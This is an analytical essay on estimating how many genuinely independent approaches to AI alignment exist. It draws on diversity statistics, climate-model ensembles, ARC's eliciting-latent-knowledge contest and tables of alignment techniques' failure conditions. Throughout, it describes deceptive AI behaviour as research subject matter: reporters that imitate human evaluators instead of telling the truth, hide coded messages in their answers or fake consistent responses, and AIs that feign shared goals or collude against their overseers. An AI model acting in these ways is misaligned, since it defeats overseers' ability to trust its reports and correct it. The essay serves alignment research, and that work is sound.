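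The equality is useful, but it can mislead in two ways. First, unlike similarity scores, correlations can be negative. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones because their errors tend to cancel, but it makes no sense to say that two attempts show as much variety as four. Second, a score for how alike two designs look is not a correlation between their outcomes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated.

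The formula doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a separate species. Leinster and Cobbold recommend it for microbes, where biologists can measure how similar two samples are but find it very hard to say whether they belong to the same species. Alignment researchers who disagree about which proposals are really different could score how similar each pair is without first agreeing how to group them into families.

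They would still have to agree on what to score. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists several ways to measure the similarity of two species. One is the percentage of genetic material they share. Another is the proportion of traits on a list that both species have or both lack. A cruder method uses their places in the biological classification. These methods can give the same two species quite different scores. Two alignment proposals can also get quite different scores if one person compares their mathematics and another compares their assumptions about the training process.

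Sets of proposals with different structures can also have the same average similarity. Suppose each of four proposals uses one of two formalisms and one of two training methods, and a pair scores 0.5 for each of these they share. In one set, two proposals combine the first formalism with the first method, and the other two combine the second formalism with the second method. In another set, each of the four possible combinations appears once. The similarity formula gives 2 for both sets, although the first contains only two different proposals and the second contains four.

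### Eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of their similarity tables distinguish the two sets. A table of correlations between attempts can be broken down into uncorrelated patterns, each describing one way in which the attempts vary together. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. Each attempt contributes 1 unit of variation, so the eigenvalues of n attempts add up to n.

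Two attempts with a correlation of 0.6 can vary in two patterns. They can do well or badly together, which has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or one can do better than the other, which has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The eigenvalues would be 2 and 0 if the correlation were 1, because the attempts would never differ, and both would be 1 if the correlation were 0.

Writing λ for an eigenvalue, the formula is

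effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For the two attempts, this formula gives 2² / (1.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.5. It is the family-share formula with p as the share of the variation that belongs to each pattern, so nobody has to sort the attempts into families.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure of the diversity of machine-learning data that uses the same shares in the entropy formula. For the two attempts, the Vendi score is about 1.65. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other Hill numbers, one of which is the eigenvalue formula above.

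Friedman and Dieng argue that average similarity ignores correlations between features, and illustrate this with objects that differ in shape and colour. The two sets of four proposals have the same structure as this example. The eigenvalue formula and the Vendi score both give 2 for the set with only two different proposals, and about 2.7 and 2.8 respectively for the set with all four combinations. The Vendi score requires a table with no negative eigenvalues. Tables that people fill in by hand may have them, a problem that Lo and colleagues had to correct in their drug ratings.

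But formulas based on eigenvalues can give a much larger effective number than the formula based on average correlation. The sum Σλ² equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, and squaring makes small correlations much smaller. If all correlations equal ρ, the effective number approaches 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ as the number of attempts grows. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 25 instead of 5. The Vendi score grows without limit in this case.

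| Formula | Twelve papers, with the similarity scores above | Fifty attempts, every pair at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation or similarity | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| Vendi score | 4.1 | 35.6 |

The formulas give different answers because they measure different things. Among the fifty attempts, one pattern common to all of them accounts for about 22% of the variation, and the remaining 78% is spread over 49 other patterns. The eigenvalue formula and the Vendi score count all this remaining variety. The average-correlation formula measures the variation left after averaging the attempts, which mostly cancels their separate variations but not the common part. Its answer, 4.6, is more relevant to someone worried that a single shared mistake has ruined every attempt. None of these numbers measures how far the failures should lower confidence that the problem is solvable.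 That requires a separate calculation of the evidence-equivalent number.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 measures of how diverse a collection of texts is. They separated three things people mean by diversity: how many categories there are, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three. If distance is 1 minus similarity, this measure contains essentially the same information as the similarity formula, so the result counts somewhat against that formula. However, they tested only whether each measure ranks collections correctly, so a measure could pass and still give an effective number several times too large.

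### Twenty-four climate models

Climate scientists face a version of this problem. Research centres build their own climate models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based most of the projections in its fourth assessment report on simple averages of about two dozen of them. Averaging works best if the models make independent errors. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) made what they believed was the first explicit attempt to estimate the effective number of models.

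They compared 24 models' simulations of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness, wind and the saltiness of the sea. For each model and quantity, they mapped the errors, scaled by how much the observed climate varies at each place. Two models count as similar if they are wrong in the same places and in the same direction.

All the models shared much of their error. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average map ranged from 52% for the least typical model to 81% for the most typical. Pennell and Reichler therefore removed from each map the part that matched the average, to look for further similarities. This changed the correlation between those two models from 36% to −13%.

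They then used two methods to find the effective number. One was the eigenvalue formula. The other correlates the models' errors at one place with their errors at a distant place, for many such pairs of places. These correlations scatter by chance, and they scatter more widely when there are fewer independent models, so the effective number can be calculated from the width of the scatter. Averaged over all the quantities, the eigenvalue formula gave about 7.5 effective models in the northern hemisphere, and the scatter method gave about 9. Adding a 25th model would have increased the information by only 1 to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent.

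With the common error left in, the eigenvalue formula gave only three to four effective models. The scatter method hardly changed, because calculating a correlation across models already subtracts their average error at each place. The average-correlation formula would have changed much more. With the common error left in, the average correlation between models was roughly 20 to 60%, depending on the quantity, which corresponds to 4.3 to 1.6 effective models. With the error removed, the average correlation was close to zero, so the formula would have counted all 24 models as independent. Even then, the eigenvalue formula showed overlap, because it squares the correlations, so positive and negative ones do not cancel.

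The effective number of models also depended on the quantity compared, ranging from about 3 to about 15 for single quantities. The low numbers came from quantities with smooth, large-scale errors, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and the high numbers from quantities with patchy errors, such as rainfall. Pennell and Reichler suggest that small-scale features allow a larger range of outcomes. Smooth maps may also have so few separate features that two of them can easily look alike by chance, in which case some of the apparent overlap would not come from anything the modellers shared.

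Nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors after the common error was removed, and in every pair the two models came from the same centre or shared code. When Pennell and Reichler removed six of these models to reduce the duplication, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the overlap was therefore not due to obvious shared origins. Pennell and Reichler point instead to similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate directly. Likewise, removing every paper with a repeated author from a list of alignment proposals could still leave far fewer distinct attempts than papers.

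As they acknowledge, their study is limited because it compares errors in simulating the present climate, and some research finds little relation between how well a model does that and how well it simulates trends. Models that overlap in one respect may overlap less in the respect that matters for a forecast.

### Agreement that is not dependence

Later researchers tried to trace the relationships between models directly. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, a 2019 review by Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, reports that Masson and Knutti grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall and drew up a family tree. Models that shared components tended to produce similar output. In 2018, Boé counted how many of four components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models had in common. Even one identical component made the results measurably more alike.

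To trace genealogy, Boé had to treat two components as the same if they had the same major version number, but different centres probably do not number their versions consistently. Modelling groups also borrow parts from each other, so the history is not a simple tree. Even when the relationships are known, it is not obvious how much less a related model should count. Comparing outputs requires no history, but two models that produce the same output through different mechanisms would wrongly look dependent.

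Abramowitz and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of independence, and they doubt that one would suit every purpose. Their main point is that some agreement is desirable, because all climate models should match the real climate wherever observations have established it. Shared use of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, need not count as dependence, because the equations are well supported. Models should differ where the evidence leaves the choice open, and copying another model's solution in those cases reduces the number of separate estimates.

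The same distinction decides whether a feature shared by every failed attempt counts as overlap. In the invented case, all attempts at the shutdown problem have failed, but the failure itself cannot count. If it did, any list of failures, however varied, would shrink to a single attempt, and no number of failures could suggest that a problem is unsolvable. Features that any solution would need, such as an agent capable enough for shutdown to matter, should not count either. The assumption that the agent maximises expected utility should count, because a designer could do without it. Anyone comparing the twelve papers should therefore keep its score of 0.3 in the table, and not remove it as Pennell and Reichler removed the common error, even though nobody can say exactly how large the score should be.

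## Grouping proposals by the objection that defeats them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano founded, ran the contest that drew 197 alignment proposals in early 2022. The judges grouped the proposals by the objections that defeated them.

The contest was about a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces it with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. The AI that runs the vault has a *predictor*, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A powerful search might find actions that let a thief take the diamond while the camera films a picture of it, so the video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have got the video right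 unless something in its calculations reflected the tampering, so in that sense it "knows" about the theft.

To get at this knowledge, developers would train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can grade its answers only in cases simple enough for them to understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get perfect marks there. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need an honest answer. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies those mistakes.

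### The builder, the breaker and the prize rule

Christiano and colleagues worked through the problem on paper as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail and a bad reporter that training could produce there. The builder can reply that the scenario makes no sense, or that training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

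Christiano and colleagues count any scenario against a proposal, however unlikely, if it is logically consistent and physically possible. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. In most of the published scenarios, the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how they affect each other, and the two networks describe the world with different variables. Christiano and colleagues admit that real systems are much messier.

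Their report works through several rounds of the game. In one, the builder penalises complicated reporters, hoping that a human simulator will be more complicated than a direct translator because it needs a whole model of how people think. The breaker answers that a direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while a human simulator does not, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. A similar but weaker objection applies to penalising slow reporters. The report leaves open whether some clever set of training questions would make direct translation faster than simulating a human.

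The contest invited other people to play the builder. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the problem, but it had to withstand every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC might publish it with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to handle.

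This rule compared each entry with the strategies that had already failed but not with the other winners, so thirty winning entries could all have been versions of one idea. ARC was also willing to pay for ideas it had already considered.

### Six families of prizewinners

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, describes the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions, and lists the prize entries by family. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and the organisers wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

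| Family | Prize entries | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help another AI | 16 | The reporter hides messages to the other AI in false answers |
| Penalise the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a sequence of reporters for more and more powerful predictors | 3 | The predictor starts to represent the world in a new way, and imitation is easier to add than a new translation |
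| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself rely on simulating a person |
| Require answers to change little when the world changes little | 1 | A small change inside the predictor may stand for a large change in the world |
| Use the reporter to make "what if" changes to the predictor | 1 | The reporter recognises the changes and fakes a consistent response |

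The largest family of proposals assumes that the truth is useful. In the most common version, the reporter is rewarded when a second AI can use its answers to guess the predictor's internal state well. An honest reporter passes on information about hidden events, which a human simulator leaves out. The easiest way to cheat is to hide a code in the wording of the answers. ARC thought this was practically always possible, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that this objection defeated.

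Many entrants anticipated this objection. They removed the spare information from the answers, for example by allowing only a few possible replies, and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. The breaker then needed a more difficult counterexample. Any video leaves some facts open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could choose between many false but consistent stories about these facts and use its choice as the code. Entrants can exclude facts as remote as those about the moon, but the video also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera. The counterexample requires that a reporter could do this efficiently. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

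The family with six entries relies on penalizing a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show. A direct translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond, while a human simulator needs the video, which comes later, so the penalty might rule out the human simulator. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond. This settles that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for reading more would stop there and answer that the diamond is safe.

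Some entrants tried to prevent this by choosing in advance which parts of the predictor the reporter may read. That fails if the predictor doesn't store each kind of fact in a fixed place. Others gave each of many reporters a random selection of parts, hoping that some selections would allow honest translation but not imitation. However, if imitation needs far fewer parts, almost any selection that allows translation also allows imitation.

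The third-largest family of proposals starts with a predictor so simple that honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Developers then improve the predictor in small steps and adjust the reporter each time, expecting a small adjustment to an honest reporter to be easier than a switch to imitating a human. ARC relates this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest. In the breaker's scenario, the predictor at some point starts representing the world in a fundamentally different way, at first for only a small part of each prediction. An honest reporter would then need a complete second translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier.

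### One premise behind most of the objections

ARC's results describe sixteen strategies, including those that won no prize. For five of them, the objection explicitly relies on the premise that imitating a person is simpler or faster than translating honestly. For about five more, it relies on a similar premise, such as that imitation requires reading fewer parts of the predictor.

One of the sixteen, for example, rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the video, since an honest reporter can tell a real diamond from a filmed picture of one and a human simulator can't. The objection is that a human simulator can make itself unpredictable by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. If imitation is much simpler and faster than honest translation, imitation with some added randomness is too. Another strategy is to look for signs that a reporter contains a model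 of human thinking. The breaker replies with a scrambled human simulator, which would still be simpler and faster than an honest reporter if the gap between imitation and honest translation is wide enough.

The premise does not account for every objection. The objection to requiring continuous answers is about how the predictor stores information, and the objection to the largest family depends on messages being easy to hide. But the contest rules required a proposal to withstand conditions that included an arbitrarily large gap in favour of imitation, unless its author could show that those conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

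The objections rely on this premise and the proposals do not, whereas the twelve invented papers on shutdown themselves shared an assumption. If imitation turns out not to be easier in real systems, about ten of ARC's sixteen objections fail, and some of the strategies they defeated might work. Evidence on that question could therefore change the assessment of more proposals than any new entry could.

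### What the count comes to

The prize list has 29 entries in six families, with 16, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 entries. The squares of these numbers add up to 307, so the family-share formula gives 29² / 307, or about 2.7. The entropy-based version gives about 3.7. Both are well below six because more than half the entries belong to one family.

The list does not match the 32 prizes. It omits Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It includes Holden Karnofsky twice, although he sat on ARC's board and could not receive a prize. ARC also describes a seventh prizewinning strategy, in which the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms, but the list names nobody for it. These gaps make little difference, because three more entries, all in a seventh family, would raise the effective number only from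 2.7 to 3.2.

The effective number depends more on how finely one divides the largest family. ARC grouped several versions of one idea there because they are conceptually similar and face the same difficulty. Depending on the version, the second AI has to guess the predictor's internal state, predict future observations, or defend the sensors against tampering. Splitting the family's sixteen entries into two families of eight would give an effective number of 4.7. Merging compression with the family that penalises reading too much, since ARC itself calls them similar, would give 2.5.

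These figures also cover only the prizewinners. About 140 of the 197 proposals received neither a prize nor an honourable mention, and ARC did not publish how many of them belonged to each family. New ideas among them, such as training in realistic simulations, could raise the effective number, and more copies of the common ideas would lower it.

### How far to trust the groups

ARC was the only judge, and it admits to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It was also sometimes unclear whether two objections were the same. ARC's counterexample to one version of the strategy that penalises reading too much was technically different from an old one but had the same structure, and ARC was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize.

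The groups also depend on how general the judge's objections are. The contest rules recommend that the breaker make a very general assumption, "you get what you train for", meaning that the model does whatever minimises the training penalty, honestly or not. A judge who treated this as the objection would put nearly all the entries in one family, while a judge who looked for the most specific objection to each entry might find almost as many families as entries. Grouping by counterexample is still better than grouping by title or author, but anyone reporting the groups needs to say how broad the objections are.

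The entrants also all worked from the same report, which had already suggested, for example, penalising a reporter that relies on the last things the predictor computes. The family with six entries develops that suggestion. In the rules, ARC told entrants that better training data alone would probably not be enough, and that it would hold proposals that only penalise bad behaviour to a higher bar. Because the entrants started with the same suggestions and guidance, their convergence is weak evidence that few other ideas exist. Proposals from people who had never seen the report would have been a better test.

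Some approaches that might help protect a real diamond had little chance because of how ARC defined the problem. A solution could use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, which excluded any method that needs much more. ARC was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering with the sensors, so it gave little weight to adding or protecting them. It also set aside proposals to avoid building systems that choose incomprehensible plans, because it expected such systems to be effective enough that someone would build them anyway.

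### Failing in the worst case and failing in practice

In this contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could show that an attempt failed by describing one consistent scenario in which it would go wrong. This was a legitimate test because the contest required a strategy that works in every such scenario. But ARC also wrote that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". A developer may only need a method that works on the systems people actually build, and the contest refuted none of the proposals by that weaker standard.

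ARC's comments suggest that some of these proposals might do quite well. ARC was not sure that its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and it expected that in practice the best compression would rely on something like honest translation in some places and imitation in others. Christiano and colleagues even thought it plausible at first sight that the simplest strategy, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, would work, but they rejected it because they could describe a case where it might not.

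A strategy that survived every counterexample could also fail in practice. The scenarios are much simpler than reality, and Christiano and colleagues thought the messiness of real systems would, if anything, make an honest reporter harder to train. They expected to need experiments eventually, but they started on paper because they could check many strategies in the time it takes to implement one.

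The worst-case and practical versions of the problem need separate estimates. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case is possible. The failures in the contest are direct evidence about that estimate, but much weaker evidence about whether some method would be good enough for real models, because nobody tried any of the proposals on one.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

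The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself moved away from looking for a better reward for the reporter. In November 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking for explanations of patterns in a model's behaviour, such as its expectation that a diamond in the room now will still be there a moment later. If the predictor then expected to see a diamond for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the camera, the system could raise an alarm. But ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. David Matolcsi, who had since left ARC, wrote in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that it was always "a little fuzzy" what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough.

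*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a newer account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that this idea is mostly set aside for now, and he admits he can't begin to say how it would work. ARC now concentrates on analysing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, without waiting for an example to turn up in tests. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs.

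That result relaxes the worst-case requirement, because the algorithm only has to be accurate on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are not random, so ARC also hopes to record the structure that training adds and use it in the estimate. ARC's long-term goal has changed less. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside review, still lists the worst case as ARC's target, and puts the number of people working on the agenda full-time at one to ten.

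One objection from the contest also applies to this work. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. In 2022, ARC used this to argue against proposals that tried to recognise a human simulator by examining its internals. In the newer account, ARC concedes that analysing a model's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if they were scrambled this way. It plans to address this by watching the whole training process and noting each structure as it appears. The contest entries and the new agenda have different central ideas, so they do not form one family, but the same obstacle could defeat both.

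*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a theorem about methods that judge a system only by what it does. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and assumes that an evaluator rewards answers the evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every system that is fully capable, as measured by the training objective, will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, honesty and imitation earn the same reward in training, so a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce either an honest system or an imitator.

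In one example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct by training on a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system could have learned to predict the engineer's opinion instead of the code's correctness. It would then approve code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Much of this formally restates what Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021, but the assumptions are different. Friedl and colleagues do not need imitation to be simpler or faster. They also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, whereas all of ARC's counterexamples depend on a mismatch between the two. Friedl and colleagues' objection to purely behavioural methods would therefore hold even without that mismatch.

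Like the barriers in complexity theory, the theorem rules out a guarantee for one class of methods and leaves the others open. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback, but they do not offer a solution. The theorem also does not cover the contest's penalty for reading too much of the predictor, because that penalty depends on more than behaviour. The theorem does not show that behavioural training will fail in practice. Real training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others, even among those that earn the same reward, and nobody knows whether this bias favours honesty.

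Other researchers have turned to methods for existing language models. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of forum posts, lists several from 2026, including a report on training a model to reveal hidden knowledge through an alternate personality. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about the truth from a model's internal activity. Its method trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, each labeled with the evaluator's quality. Developers then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve.

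This method is close to a strategy from the contest, in which a reporter learns from a series of increasingly careful judges and must then extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC considered labelling each judgment with the judge's position in the series, but objected that the model might learn how the judgments were produced, and then behave badly when asked about a judge that could never have produced any of them. The same objection applies to this method, so under ARC's grouping it belongs to a family that the contest had already rejected. But unlike the 2022 entries, it is meant for existing language models, so experiments can show whether it works on them.

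## Scoring approaches against a table of assumptions

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argues that most plans for aligning AI miss the same difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while the goals it learned in training will carry over much less well. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced humans clever enough to invent birth control.

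In a footnote, Soares sorts about fifteen approaches by whether they deal with the sharp left turn. Three, all supported by MIRI, address part of it. A fourth, John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, might help if it succeeds far more than Soares expects. That work relies on the hypothesis that the world determines which concepts are useful, so that people could recognise the concepts of a very alien mind. Two more approaches might make systems slightly safer once someone else has solved the central problem. At least nine others, including ELK and Drexler's AI services, either assume the problem won't arise or try to avoid it.

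The footnote amounts to a table with one row for each approach and a single column. A fuller table has a column for each assumption an approach may need, or for each *failure condition*, a circumstance in which a technique would probably not work. Someone marks each cell yes, no or unclear, then compares the rows. Approaches with similar rows will probably fail for similar reasons, so they count as fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. A single yes-or-no column isn't enough for this comparison because it can distinguish at most two kinds of approach.

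Even on Soares's own account, the nine plans he faults don't all share the same flaw. He thinks ELK and a plan by Vivek Hebbar both assume that an AI gains most of its abilities through training, which would let people correct its goals at each step. A sharp left turn would defeat both plans. But Andrew Critch hopes that AI companies will agree not to race, and Soares objects that they won't agree. That objection has nothing to do with how an AI's abilities develop.

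Several of the researchers replied in the comments under the post. Rohin Shah agreed that his plans do little about a sharp left turn, but said he doesn't expect one. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that his work on truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. All three accept Soares's entries for them in the table, but Shah and Ngo doubt that the column matters as much as Soares thinks.

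Other replies disputed individual cells of the table. A researcher on the ELK project objected that Soares had misdescribed it, because the project doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, since the AI might not know. Stuart Armstrong complained that Soares had concentrated on a minor aspect of his method, and Wentworth said Soares was wrong about what Wentworth spent most of his time on. Soares had warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans, and he had shown only a few of his summaries to the people whose work they described. A table that someone fills in from memory, without quoting the proposals, can easily make different approaches look alike.

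Christiano questioned where the column came from. He wrote that researchers at ARC look at many approaches, see why each fails, and try to describe what the failures have in common. He didn't think Soares had found the sharp left turn this way, because existing strategies fail for more basic reasons. Nobody had an example of a strategy that overcame those and then failed because of a sharp left turn. This is a good reason to trust the column less than the objections in ARC's contest, each of which defeated a particular proposal. The dispute has continued. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, lists Quintin Pope's 2023 argument that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn and Beren Millidge's 2024 argument that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities.

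Soares considers alignment "normally hard" rather than unsolvable, and thinks that very few people are working on it. He doubts that natural abstractions will succeed, but writes that if he could say the same of "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas", he would start to think the odds were favourable. If each agenda had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95% with a hundred agendas and 11% with four.

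### Seven techniques and seven failure conditions

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai filled in a larger table in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, first released in October 2025. They were interested in defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that one still works when another fails. Like N-version programming, it works well only if the safeguards rarely fail together. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to the question of which alignment techniques would fail in the same circumstances.

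Three of the seven techniques train a model on judgments of its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make the judgments, and in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI makes them according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

The other four are more varied. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering involves finding the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthening or weakening them. Scientist AI is a design for a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, developers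 train a new AI to reproduce the combined result, and the process repeats.

The columns are seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance that safety requires.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
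- Collusion: AIs that should check each other cooperate against the people in charge.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging how well a system did a task is not much easier than doing the task.
- Generalisation: training for good behaviour has dangerous effects in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition.

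| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
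| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai divide the techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation require few extra resources and share almost all their weaknesses, because all three fit into the usual way of training language models and rely on evaluation being easy. Scientist AI and iterated amplification require many more resources but avoid most of those weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering fall in between on resources, and they complement each other because, for every condition except generalisation, at least one of the two is not vulnerable.

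Dung and Mai put debate and representation engineering together in the last group because they make a promising combination, which requires them to have different weaknesses. Counting the three groups as three distinct approaches would therefore treat two of the least similar techniques in the table as one.

Dung and Mai's text contradicts their table in three cells. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they warn that AIs working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude. They also mark the capability column as unclear for Scientist AI, but conclude in the text that the technique does have this weakness, because very capable systems could be dangerous even without goals.

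These differences affect the paper's recommendation of Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest weaknesses. Iterated amplification has two weaknesses in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four in the text. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as highly exploratory, and someone else could defend different answers in many of the cells.

### What the table says about research attempts

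Dung and Mai wanted to know whether safeguards will fail together, but their table also helps to count attempts at solving alignment. Each column corresponds to an assumption. For example, a technique that fails when evaluating a task is as hard as doing it relies on the assumption that evaluation is easier. Four of the seven techniques rely on this assumption, and six rely on the assumption that training for good behaviour generalises safely.

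High cost matters to someone choosing safeguards, because companies will not use a technique they can't afford. But an expensive technique may still meet the requirements of the problem, so someone counting attempts may want to leave out the cost column.

Two techniques that can't run in the same system still count as two attempts, although they offer no joint protection. Compatibility therefore matters only when assessing them as safeguards. Dung and Mai point out that human feedback combines easily with representation engineering, whereas Scientist AI needs new designs and training methods that may not combine with existing ones.

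Shared strengths also mean different things for the two questions. Representation engineering and iterated amplification have the same answer in five columns, but four of those answers are "no". They share only one weakness, generalisation, so as safeguards they overlap much less than AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, which share six. For counting attempts, a shared "no" might mean that two techniques work similarly, or might be a coincidence. For example, representation engineering avoids collusion because it doesn't use one AI to check another. According to the table, iterated amplification avoids it too, although it uses many AIs at once.

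The seven techniques are not yet failures in the sense used for counting. A technique has a non-negligible chance of failing if its failure condition holds, but nobody has shown that all seven conditions hold. An effective number calculated from this table therefore describes the variety of the techniques, and would describe the variety of the failures only if all seven failed.

### Calculating the effective number

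The simplest measure of similarity between two techniques is the share of columns in which they have the same answer. An "unclear" in one row counts as half a match with a "yes" or "no" in the other. For example, human feedback and debate agree on capability, emergent misalignment, evaluation and generalisation, disagree on deception and collusion, and get half a match for cost. That makes 4.5 matches out of 7, or a similarity of 0.64. The full matrix, in matches out of 7, is:

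| | Human | AI | Weak | Debate | Repr. | Scientist | Amplif. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AI feedback | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak-to-strong | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Debate | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Representation engineering | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
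| Iterated amplification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The entries add up to 191, so the similarities add up to 191 / 7, or about 27.3. The similarity formula gives 7² / 27.3, or about 1.8 effective techniques out of seven. The squared similarities add up to 20, so the eigenvalue formula gives 7² / 20, or 2.45.

Using the text instead of the table for the three disputed cells changes these results only to 1.72 and 2.42. Leaving out the cost column gives 1.79 and 2.43. Changes to individual cells therefore affect the effective number much less than they affect the paper's advice about which techniques to pursue.

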